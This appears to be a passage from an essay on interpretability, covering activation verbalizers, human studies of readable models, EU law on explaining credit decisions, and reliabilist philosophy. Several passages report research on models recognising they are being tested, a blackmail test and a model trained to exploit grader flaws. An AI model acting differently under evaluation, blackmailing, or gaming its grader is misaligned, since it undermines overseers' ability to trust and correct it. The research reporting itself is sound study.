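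Other results indicate that descriptions can support reconstruction without being true. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions could identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues examined the verbalizers that Anthropic released for four open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the verbalizers' descriptions. Yet a language model given only the descriptions correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the text's topic, sentiment or grammar.

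So a description can be useful even if most of its claims are false, but the reader has to know which parts to rely on. Lek and colleagues also retrained verbalizers for three models and found that false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for the Claude models.

Lek and colleagues think the problem arises partly because the reconstructor makes a single best guess. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is still zero and the description earns no extra reward. They propose rewarding descriptions that help remove random noise from an activation, which gives credit for such partial information. In three models, this limited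 the growth of false claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness, though the reward still doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

Developers could also use a reconstructor that had no part in training the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between the score from an independent reconstructor and the score from the one trained alongside the verbalizer. An independent reconstructor trained only on true descriptions would not have learned to treat "cats" as meaning dogs, so it would expose the swap.

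### Editing descriptions and looking for other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on reconstruction alone. In one test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and the verbalizer had already mentioned a rabbit before that line began. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to change the model's activation:

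new activation = old activation + a multiple of (AR(edited description) − AR(original description))

This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some other completions were odd or incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, but the researchers used a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning.

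Adding "mouse" to a description might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second test avoids this problem by using an edit that names no number. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The resulting change in the activation produced more odd numbers than a random change did.

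Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may simply have responded as if someone had rewritten its instructions. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but the activation might hold a belief, a copy of the task or a tendency towards certain outputs. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but it matters less to a developer who wants to know whether the reward formula influenced the answer.

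Anthropic also used the method to investigate problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model switched language, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. Even if the descriptions were wrong about many details, they led to a prediction that people could confirm by reading the data, without relying on the verbalizer.

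In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. A separate method, based on sparse autoencoder features, also indicated this, and that the model drew on its own answer more than on the calculator's.

Claims about whether a model recognises that it is being tested are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this recognition in descriptions for 26 per cent of problems on a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test questions more realistic, and separately pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The frequency of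 the signs generally changed as expected.

These checks make it likely that the verbalizer responds to some real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference could be artificial wording or the format of a test, since either would change under the same conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the figures are useful only for comparison, so 26 per cent doesn't mean the model suspected a test 26 per cent of the time.

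### Whether a verbalizer adds anything to the text

A verbalizer could produce an impressive description without revealing anything about the model. It might recover the input text from the activation and then draw on its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two older methods. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts activations into a language model without training it. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, the researchers gave the same kind of model the original text and no activations:

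| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| Activations, using LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Activations, using Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

On average, neither method beat simply reading the text. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer's output contains anything specific to the model it is supposed to describe.

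Li and colleagues then trained the model under study, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of imaginary people with imaginary favourite foods and sports. Both methods scored zero on every question about these people. When the researchers trained only the verbalizer on the biographies, accuracy ranged from 12 to 50 per cent, although a faithful verbalizer should have given no answers. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizers probably also drew on their own training.

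The experiments used small models and did not test natural language autoencoders, whose verbalizers start as copies of the model under study. Starting from a copy makes a mismatch in knowledge less likely, but it also makes it harder to tell where a claim comes from. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent had to find out why a specially trained model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The model had learned about these habits from invented documents describing flaws in the system that graded its answers. With a verbalizer but no access to the training data, the agent found the reason 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools.

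But the verbalizer started as a copy of that same model, so its weights already held what the model had learned from the invented documents. It could have recalled their content without reading any of it from the activation. This hardly matters for the agent's purpose, since the model under study had learned from the same documents, but it means the agent's success isn't clear evidence that the descriptions were true of particular activations.

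*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives some evidence that verbalizers draw on activations. In its system, one language model describes the activations of others, using a small adapter to convert them. The verbalizer doesn't see the source text, and the experiments indicate that the adapter supplies the facts specific to each input. But the paper presents the results as a readout of what an activation contains, not as an explanation of what causes the model's output.

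### What people must trust instead

A verbalizer fits the displacement argument better than LIME does, because it is a full-sized language model, as opaque as the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a black box and acknowledge that it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If a developer accepts a description because its reconstruction score is high, the opacity has moved from the activation to the verbalizer. He couldn't read the activation before, and now he has to trust a description without being able to trace how the verbalizer produced it, even though false descriptions can also get high scores.

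A developer can instead treat the description as a hypothesis. He can check its claims about the text against the text itself, change an activation to test a claim about its effects, or search the training data for a suspected cause. He doesn't need to understand the verbalizer to do this, so the regress doesn't begin. These tests reduce opacity for the claims he has tested. Sparse autoencoders allow similar tests, and their simpler arithmetic leaves less room for invented details, although people still have to trust the labels.

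A verbalizer, however, produces claims far faster than people can test them. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and running it on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which activations to describe and which claims to test.

Omissions from a description are even harder to check. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. This suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's responses, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement left it out. In the test with the oddly behaved model, verbalizers trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual habits but not of their common cause. Šekrst and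 Geld worry that a regulator might take the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. To rule out a hidden motive, the regulator would need to know that the verbalizer would have described it at that layer and token if it had been there.

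## What people do with readable models and explanations

A regulator can draw the wrong conclusion from a true description of a model by taking the lack of anything suspicious in it as proof that nothing is wrong. People can make similar mistakes with any display, including a formula that is itself the model. They may have too much to take in, or lack the knowledge of medicine or of the data needed to judge it. They may read more into a display than it shows, or trust it because it looks clear. High fidelity doesn't prevent these mistakes, so researchers have to watch people use the displays.

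### Guessing what a formula will return

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning that they put them on record before collecting any data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model:

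price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people among five groups. Two groups used this model, but only one of them could see its weights. Two more used a model with eight variables, again with or without the weights, and the last group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them. Any differences in behavior among the groups that had a model were therefore due to how the researchers had presented it.

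Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the short formula guessed its predictions much better than the other groups did. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. But showing people all eight weights of the longer model didn't help. That group guessed worse than the others, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

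In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and to say how a small change to the input would alter it. Accuracy on these tasks fell as the number of calculations in the model grew, even though researchers usually consider such models readable.

### Following a model when it is right and when it is wrong

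On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to stay closer to the predictions of a short formula they could read than to those of an eight-variable black box, but found no significant difference. Although people reported slightly more confidence in the short formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, this difference didn't reappear in the second experiment.

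The third experiment used another measure of how far people follow advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $700,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $850,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weights again did not differ significantly between the short formula and the eight-variable black box.

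The researchers also wanted to know whether people would catch a large mistake. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives:

(3 × $350,000) + (726 × $1,000) − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. Few buyers would pay $700,000 more for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the weights seemed best placed to notice this, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw a black box. The table gives the size of this gap in each experiment, calculated from the reported statistics:

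| Experiment | People in the experiment | How much closer people stayed to the wrong prediction when they could see the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 750 | 0.34 |
| 3. People estimated every price before meeting the model | 1,000 | No difference found |
| 4. No warning about the apartment | 397 | 0.37 |
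| 4. With a warning about the apartment | 403 | No difference found |

These effects are modest, but they run against the common assumption that transparency helps people spot errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who saw the weights may have been too busy with the numbers to notice the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Or, having correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, they may have kept their own estimates close to that guess. The gap remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, so the second explanation can't fully account for it. The gap disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination, which fits the first explanation.

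The participants were not property experts, and they received a flat fee, so mistakes did not reduce their pay. They also used only one kind of model. A doctor who works with the hospital's points formula every day might do better.

The researchers themselves benefited from being able to read the model. They had seen its weight of $350,000 per bathroom, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. They say that finding such a case in a black box would have been harder. The weights therefore helped people who were looking for faults and had time to think, but distracted people who were estimating prices. This is a reason not to show everyone the formula by default, but not a reason to withhold it from people who check the model.

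### A curve that needed medical knowledge

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could use its predictions to decide whom to treat at home. The model was a kind of generalized additive model (GAM), so people could inspect the effect of each variable separately. It had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

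Doctors knew that pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Suppose that 20 in 100 of these patients would die without intensive care and 5 in 100 die with it, compared with 10 in 100 other pneumonia patients. The model's lower risk estimate for patients with asthma matches these death rates, but if a hospital sent them home because of it, four times as many of them would die.

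*NODE-GAM* (2021), which presents a newer kind of GAM, uses this case to warn against reading GAMs as accounts of cause and effect. It also recommends GAMs for finding biases hidden in data.

The case supports the critics in one respect. People could see exactly how asthma affected the model's predictions, but the model didn't show that intensive care was the reason. They had to know that already, and a programmer without medical training might have approved the model.

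The case counts against them in another respect. Doctors could apply their knowledge only because they could see what the model had learned. A neural network trained on the same records could have picked up the same pattern without anyone noticing. Making the pattern visible reduced opacity, because it turned a hidden fault into the question of why patients with asthma had died less often, which a doctor can answer without understanding any algorithm.

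However, doctors noticed this pattern because it contradicted what they knew. A distortion that matched their expectations would be harder to catch. For example, if hospitals had treated their oldest patients less intensively, the model would exaggerate the danger of age. A doctor who saw risk climbing steeply after 80 would probably not find that strange.

### What data scientists overlooked

People who build models for a living can also lack knowledge and misplace their trust. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020) planted faults in US census records from 1994, which were used to train a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as a careless developer might do with missing entries. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at that age.

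They gave the data and a trained model to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six also received charts of a GAM, and five received SHAP charts of a black box with almost the same accuracy. The researchers asked questions designed to bring out six problems, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
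| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| One type of employer recorded under several names | 1 |
| Two variables for the same level of education | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The participants noticed fewer than half of the problems on average, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test that agreed with the SHAP chart and took this as confirmation that nothing was wrong, but the test was bound to agree because it used the same faulty ages.

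Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They showed about half of them charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but about as willing to put it into use. Few in either group voiced any suspicion. Across the whole survey, only 18 per cent rated the model's readiness as low, and 14 per cent were neutral.

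Depending on the type of chart, between 2 and 6 per cent of participants accurately described what its score axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all. Some of the 11 data scientists in the first study trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. That is a poor reason to trust them, particularly since popular explanation methods often disagree with one another. Participants in the HIVE study of bird photographs accepted more than half of the wrong predictions that came with explanations.

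People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less effort. When the names were scrambled, GAM users were also more doubtful about the model. These results give some support for preferring readable models to explanations added afterwards, although most people still recommended the model whichever chart they saw.

### Answers that a display does not contain

People can also read a chart correctly and then use it to answer a question it doesn't address. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP chart of each input's share of the score, a counterfactual explanation with the smallest changes that would have improved the score, and "what-if"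 curves, each showing how the score would vary if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

The participants usually understood what each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked for something an explanation didn't contain, the participants rarely said it was missing, and instead based an answer on a guess about how the explanation worked. Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs in the smallest change were the ones that had mattered most. All nine ranked the inputs by the slope or shape of their what-if curves and assumed the curves would hold for other applicants. Four used the sign and size of an input's share to predict how changing that input would affect the score.

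The hospital's points formula shows why these inferences fail. The 62-year-old smoker has 4 points for age and 3 for smoking. The smallest change that would take her below the threshold for the drug is being a non-smoker, even though age gave her more points. A what-if display would show a bigger jump for diabetes, which is worth 4 points, than for smoking, but diabetes contributed nothing to her score because she doesn't have it. People also can't tell from an input's share whether to raise or lower that input, as the earlier example of two models with the same Shapley value showed.

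Xuan and colleagues next gave the participants all three explanations at once, which together contained every answer. This did not reliably correct the mistakes. Some people kept using their favourite explanation for everything and took any apparent match with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable new explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people why their first inference was wrong. So a person can have accurate, complete and readable information and still hold a false belief about the model.

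### Explaining a refusal to the person refused

European law now recognises that disclosing an algorithm may explain nothing to the person affected. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide it. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna Administrative Court held that the customer should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula behind the score and certain specific values. It asked the EU's highest court what the law required in practice.

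The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his or her personal data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen adds that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

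This follows because opacity is relative to a person. A formula that makes the credit score transparent to a statistician may leave the customer knowing no more than before. Formulas can still be useful. One as short as the hospital's, with a sentence about each input, might well meet the standard, and a regulator could use a much longer one to check whether the company's explanation is true.

The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Buijsman defended. Xuan and colleagues' interviews show how people could misread it. If the company says that the customer would have passed with no late payments on file, the customer may wrongly conclude that late payments counted most. But to challenge the refusal, the customer only needs to know that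 the late payments made the difference, and can then check whether the record of them is correct.

The customer still has to trust that the company's account matches what its program does. The judgment partly addresses this problem. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An official can therefore examine material that the customer never sees, but this helps only if the official has the skill to understand it.

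### Whether better displays and training help

Supporters of interpretability can reply that these are faults in people's habits and the design of displays, and that both can improve. The evidence for this is good in some areas but limited in others.

The apartment experiments support simple changes to displays. The red warning improved people's estimates of the unusual apartment by about a third of a standard deviation, and brought those who saw the weights level with those who saw a black box. The warning also helped with an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, though a gap of 0.16 standard deviations remained between the two groups, which was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The warning's practical use is limited because the researchers knew in advance which apartments were odd. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual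 cases, but users would then have to rely on that model too.

Asking people for their own estimate first may also help. In the third experiment, participants gave their estimates first, and seeing the weights did no measurable harm. That experiment differed from the others in several ways, so the order may not be the reason.

The best recent evidence on training comes from Xuan and colleagues, who ran a randomised experiment with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation and a short note about it. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why. A third group had the same chatbot, but it also gave them a second explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. For six of the test questions, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

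| What people had beforehand | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, what-if curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and a note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explained its limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also gave a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot produced gains of 37 and 44 percentage points after about seven minutes of conversation. With the SHAP chart, people's accuracy on the questions that the explanation did answer rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. It should have fallen if they had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. People who used a chatbot also spent longer on the study than those who didn't, which may explain part of the gain. The extra time can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbots, since people spent nearly the same time with each.

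The chatbot is opaque because it is a language model, but the researchers limited what users had to take from it on trust. Ordinary programs calculated the explanations, and people had written down in advance what each kind of explanation can and cannot show. Participants took the test without the chatbot, so it measured what they had learned and not whether they could repeat its answers. However, they took it immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the learning lasts. Even the best-performing groups missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

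The evidence for ordinary training is weaker. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. But the differences in their confidence were small, and experienced people may differ from beginners in other ways. The researchers also gave everyone a tutorial, and most still couldn't describe the charts. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in income around age 38, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts.

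Improvements also need to be tested by what people can do with them, because ratings may mislead. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews, then had a language model explain a classifier's decisions in those terms, such as whether a review contained details of personal experience. In a second study, 166 people compared these explanations with ones that highlighted the words most important to the classifier, and rated the written ones favourably on understandability, trust and persuasiveness, among other qualities. But people may like an explanation because it matches how they already think, even if the classifier works differently, and in that case a more persuasive explanation does more harm.

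Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that the benefit of a medical system depends on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs as well as on its accuracy. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good than a better black box. But this can't be assumed, because in the apartment experiments the people who understood the short formula best did not use it any better. A hospital could test this by giving some doctors the points formula and others only the scores, including a few patients for whom the formula is badly wrong, and counting how often each group overrules it.

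## Whether the opacity that remains matters

A hospital that compares how many mistakes doctors make with and without access to a formula is judging the model by its results. Several philosophers think such evidence can justify relying on a model that nobody understands. If they are right, the opacity that remains after every remedy has been tried may often be harmless.

### Reliability in place of transparency

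Durán defends the most developed version of this view. Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a cup on the table without knowing how the retina works. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to algorithms. In the 2026 version, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true, or scientifically sound, most of the time. By this Durán means a tendency to be right across a suitable range of cases, so a good record is not enough. A network that has correctly diagnosed 20 easy patients may lack this tendency.

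Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for signs of it outside the algorithm, which he calls reliability indicators. He compares them to the reasons for trusting a microscope: its makers applied the laws of optics, its user knows what to look for, and other scientists can judge disputed observations. For algorithms, he describes three types:

- **Technical performance** covers how developers collect data, choose settings, test the program and handle errors. Past failures count too. The makers of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, did not test its software thoroughly, and it gave patients overdoses of radiation.
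- **Scientific practice** covers the accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge that developers build into the system.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers what happens when other scientists debate the outputs, try to replicate them and compare them with what they already know.

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. It used an established search method and a graph of known relations among diseases, genes and drugs. Another researcher then warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted limits on when to rely on the system's proposal. He concludes that the first two types of indicator would not have been enough without this debate.

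His chapter also uses the same graph as an example of transparency, because it shows which proteins the drug blocks. So his indicators depend more on a system's inner workings than his definition suggests.

### A classifier that passed its technical tests

Durán contrasts BenevolentAI with Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces. To rule out that the network had merely memorised its data, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to 48 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. When they changed the network's design and retrained it on the real labels, its accuracy matched that of the original design.

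The network does well on several technical indicators, but Durán considers it unreliable because its makers did not connect it to what is known about crime from criminology, psychology or the law. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis".

His verdict is surely right, and the test with random labels shows why technical checks were not enough. The test can expose memorisation, but it can't show that a network relied on a shortcut. If the people in one set of photographs happened to smile more, a network that relied on smiles would score well on the real labels and no better than chance on random ones, just as Wu and Zhang's did.

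But Durán can dismiss the network so confidently only because people already know a lot about crime. If a network appeared to detect a poorly understood disease from a scan, a lack of connection to existing theory would not show whether it had found a new sign of the disease or a flaw in the scans. Durán accepts that in such cases researchers could become justified in believing the output of a system built from data alone, for example after clinical trials. They could also examine what the network responds to, which would be quicker in the case of the smiles.

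### Asking the same question about the indicators

Durán and Jongsma ask what reason a person has to believe that an explanation describes a black box correctly. We can ask the same about the indicators. Suppose a company tells a doctor that its network passed validation, that experts helped to build it and that specialists accept its results. The doctor has not seen the data or met the experts, so he can't rule out that the company tested the network only on easy cases. If a doubtful heatmap moves the problem from the network to the heatmap, a doubtful validation report seems to move it to the report.

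In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism avoids the "algorithm regress" because it doesn't require anyone to open the algorithm. A validation report is not another algorithm, but their objection to heatmaps was that the viewer had no reason to believe them, and a doctor may also have no reason to believe a report.

A reliabilist has a better answer. On Durán's definition, the network has to be reliable, but the doctor doesn't have to prove that it is, just as people don't have to prove that their eyes work before believing the cup is there. No regress begins, because nobody has to supply a further reason. But supporters of explanation tools can say the same. If LIME reliably identifies the words that affected an output, a doctor is also justified in believing its explanation, however little he knows about LIME. Durán and Jongsma require reasons for explanations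 but only reliability for algorithms, and the same standard should apply to both.

In practice, the doctor needs evidence that the network is reliable, since promotional material may be just as impressive for an unreliable one. Durán admits that people have limited access to some indicators, that indicators can conflict, and that their importance varies by setting and over time. Some of the expertise he values consists of undocumented decisions and "non-verbal practices" within a team. A doctor elsewhere can't examine these, so if the doctor relies on them, the opacity has moved from the network to the people who built it.

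Other indicators are much easier to check. The doctor's hospital can count how many of its own patients the network diagnosed correctly, and a second person can repeat the count. The doctor then has to take less on trust, just as he does when someone counts matching outputs to test an explanation. Reliabilism and explanation tools both need evidence that people can check without understanding everything that produced it, so the displacement argument is no more damaging to reliabilism than to explanation tools.

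### Reliable in one place and at one time

A count of correct diagnoses can also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a toxic factory that raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal district. A network correctly learns to diagnose serious cancer there when a scan is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the network still gives the same diagnosis, so some patients have operations they don't need. Nobody notices, because patients who recover after an unnecessary operation seem to have been cured.

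They argue that only randomised controlled trials, and not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, could reveal this overtreatment. Researchers would randomly choose which patients to treat with the network's help, then compare how the groups fared. But a trial that ended before the factory closed would have led to the network's approval, so someone would have to know when to run another. Transparency could help because if doctors could see that the network used the postal district, anyone who knew about the closure could ask whether it should still do so.

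Véliz and colleagues also contrast algorithms with aspirin, which doctors prescribed long before anyone understood how it worked. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

Grote makes a similar point about place in response to the philosopher Alex John London, who thinks medicine should judge machine learning as it judges drugs, preferably by randomised trials. Grote agrees that patient outcomes are what matter. But researchers often expect a drug's effects in a well-designed trial to carry over to ordinary care, whereas a network may fail at another hospital in the same city because staff there use different cameras, label data differently or treat different patients. One network for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because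 the lighting was poor.

Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. This would be a good reason to investigate before using the system there, though it does not necessarily mean the system was wrong.

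Grote's other complaint is that computational reliabilism is "too vague". Under the 2021 version, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than results that an unreliable process produces by luck. Grote objects that a network could then count as reliable just for being slightly better than a poor one. The 2026 requirement that outputs be true "most of the time" is stricter, but a network that is wrong about four patients in ten would still meet it. Durán and Jongsma reply to their critics that the list of indicators is open and could include estimates of a network's uncertainty, which Grote had discussed. A longer list would give a hospital more to look at, but the hospital still wouldn't know how much evidence is enough. Grote prefers networks designed to use medical knowledge.

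Even a justified belief in an algorithm's output does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that reports a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the report and put safety first, so understanding the algorithm better would not resolve their disagreement, though it might if the algorithm recommended a treatment instead of reporting a risk. Véliz and colleagues point out that a recommendation of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and a patient can't question that judgement if nobody can find it.

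### Evidence that connects a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) considers how scientists use models to understand phenomena such as diseases. She argues that the main obstacle to this understanding is link uncertainty rather than a neural network's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about.

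Two of Sullivan's examples are a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Their makers used roughly the same method. But doctors already know that the look of a mole is evidence of melanoma, whereas the supposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. People can therefore learn more about the world from the melanoma network. She reasons that opacity can't explain this difference, because the networks are about equally opaque.

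This shows that the link matters, but not that opacity makes no difference. If two plants grow in equally poor soil and the one with more light does better, the soil may still be limiting the growth of both. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, argue that poor understanding of deep networks limits what people can understand with them. Sullivan's claim is untenable, they say, if "understanding" means being able to explain why something happens. A doctor may learn from the melanoma network that photographs contain enough information to identify the cancer. But to explain which signs distinguish it from a harmless mole, he would need to know which signs the network uses.

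Dermatologists' knowledge of moles supports the network only if the network relies on the same signs they do. Checking this requires learning something about the network. Sullivan accepts this but thinks existing interpretability techniques provide enough detail. Her position therefore depends on the fidelity of those techniques, which varies widely.

The network for predicting sexual orientation shows how examining the way a model works can change the evidence for a link. Its makers wanted to support a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, so they needed the network to respond to facial structure. Sullivan reports in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that heatmaps showed it relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle. Its accuracy was therefore poor evidence for the theory.

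### Higher stakes

In that later paper, Sullivan argues that how much transparency people need also depends on what would happen if they were wrong. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A simple calculation, which is not hers, shows why the consequences affect how much evidence is enough. Suppose accepting a true claim brings a benefit b and accepting a false one does harm c, while rejecting it does neither. Accepting it is worthwhile on average if:

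probability that the claim is true > c ÷ (b + c)

A probability above 50 per cent is enough if the harm equals the benefit, but it must exceed 95 per cent if the harm is 19 times the benefit.

Sullivan concludes that when mistakes with an opaque model would be more serious, researchers need stronger outside evidence that the model's patterns hold in the world. They also need stronger evidence that they have correctly identified those patterns in the model, even if this requires a more demanding interpretability method. She thinks claims about faces and sexual orientation need especially strong evidence, because people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. A network that reads handwritten numbers needs much less. The second requirement gives the inside of the model a larger role than her earlier argument did. She is still discussing when a model can explain something,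 but similar reasoning would apply to whether a hospital should use one.

What people need to know can also depend on what others owe them. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) compares a doctor and a judge who both rely on opaque models that use a person's postal district. The doctor offers a patient extra cancer screening because an old toxic site has raised the risk in her area, which seems a reasonable explanation. The judge refuses a prisoner parole because people from his area are often arrested. The prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what he would do, not on what his neighbours have done. The models are equally opaque and the explanations have the same form, but only the patient's explanation is good enough.

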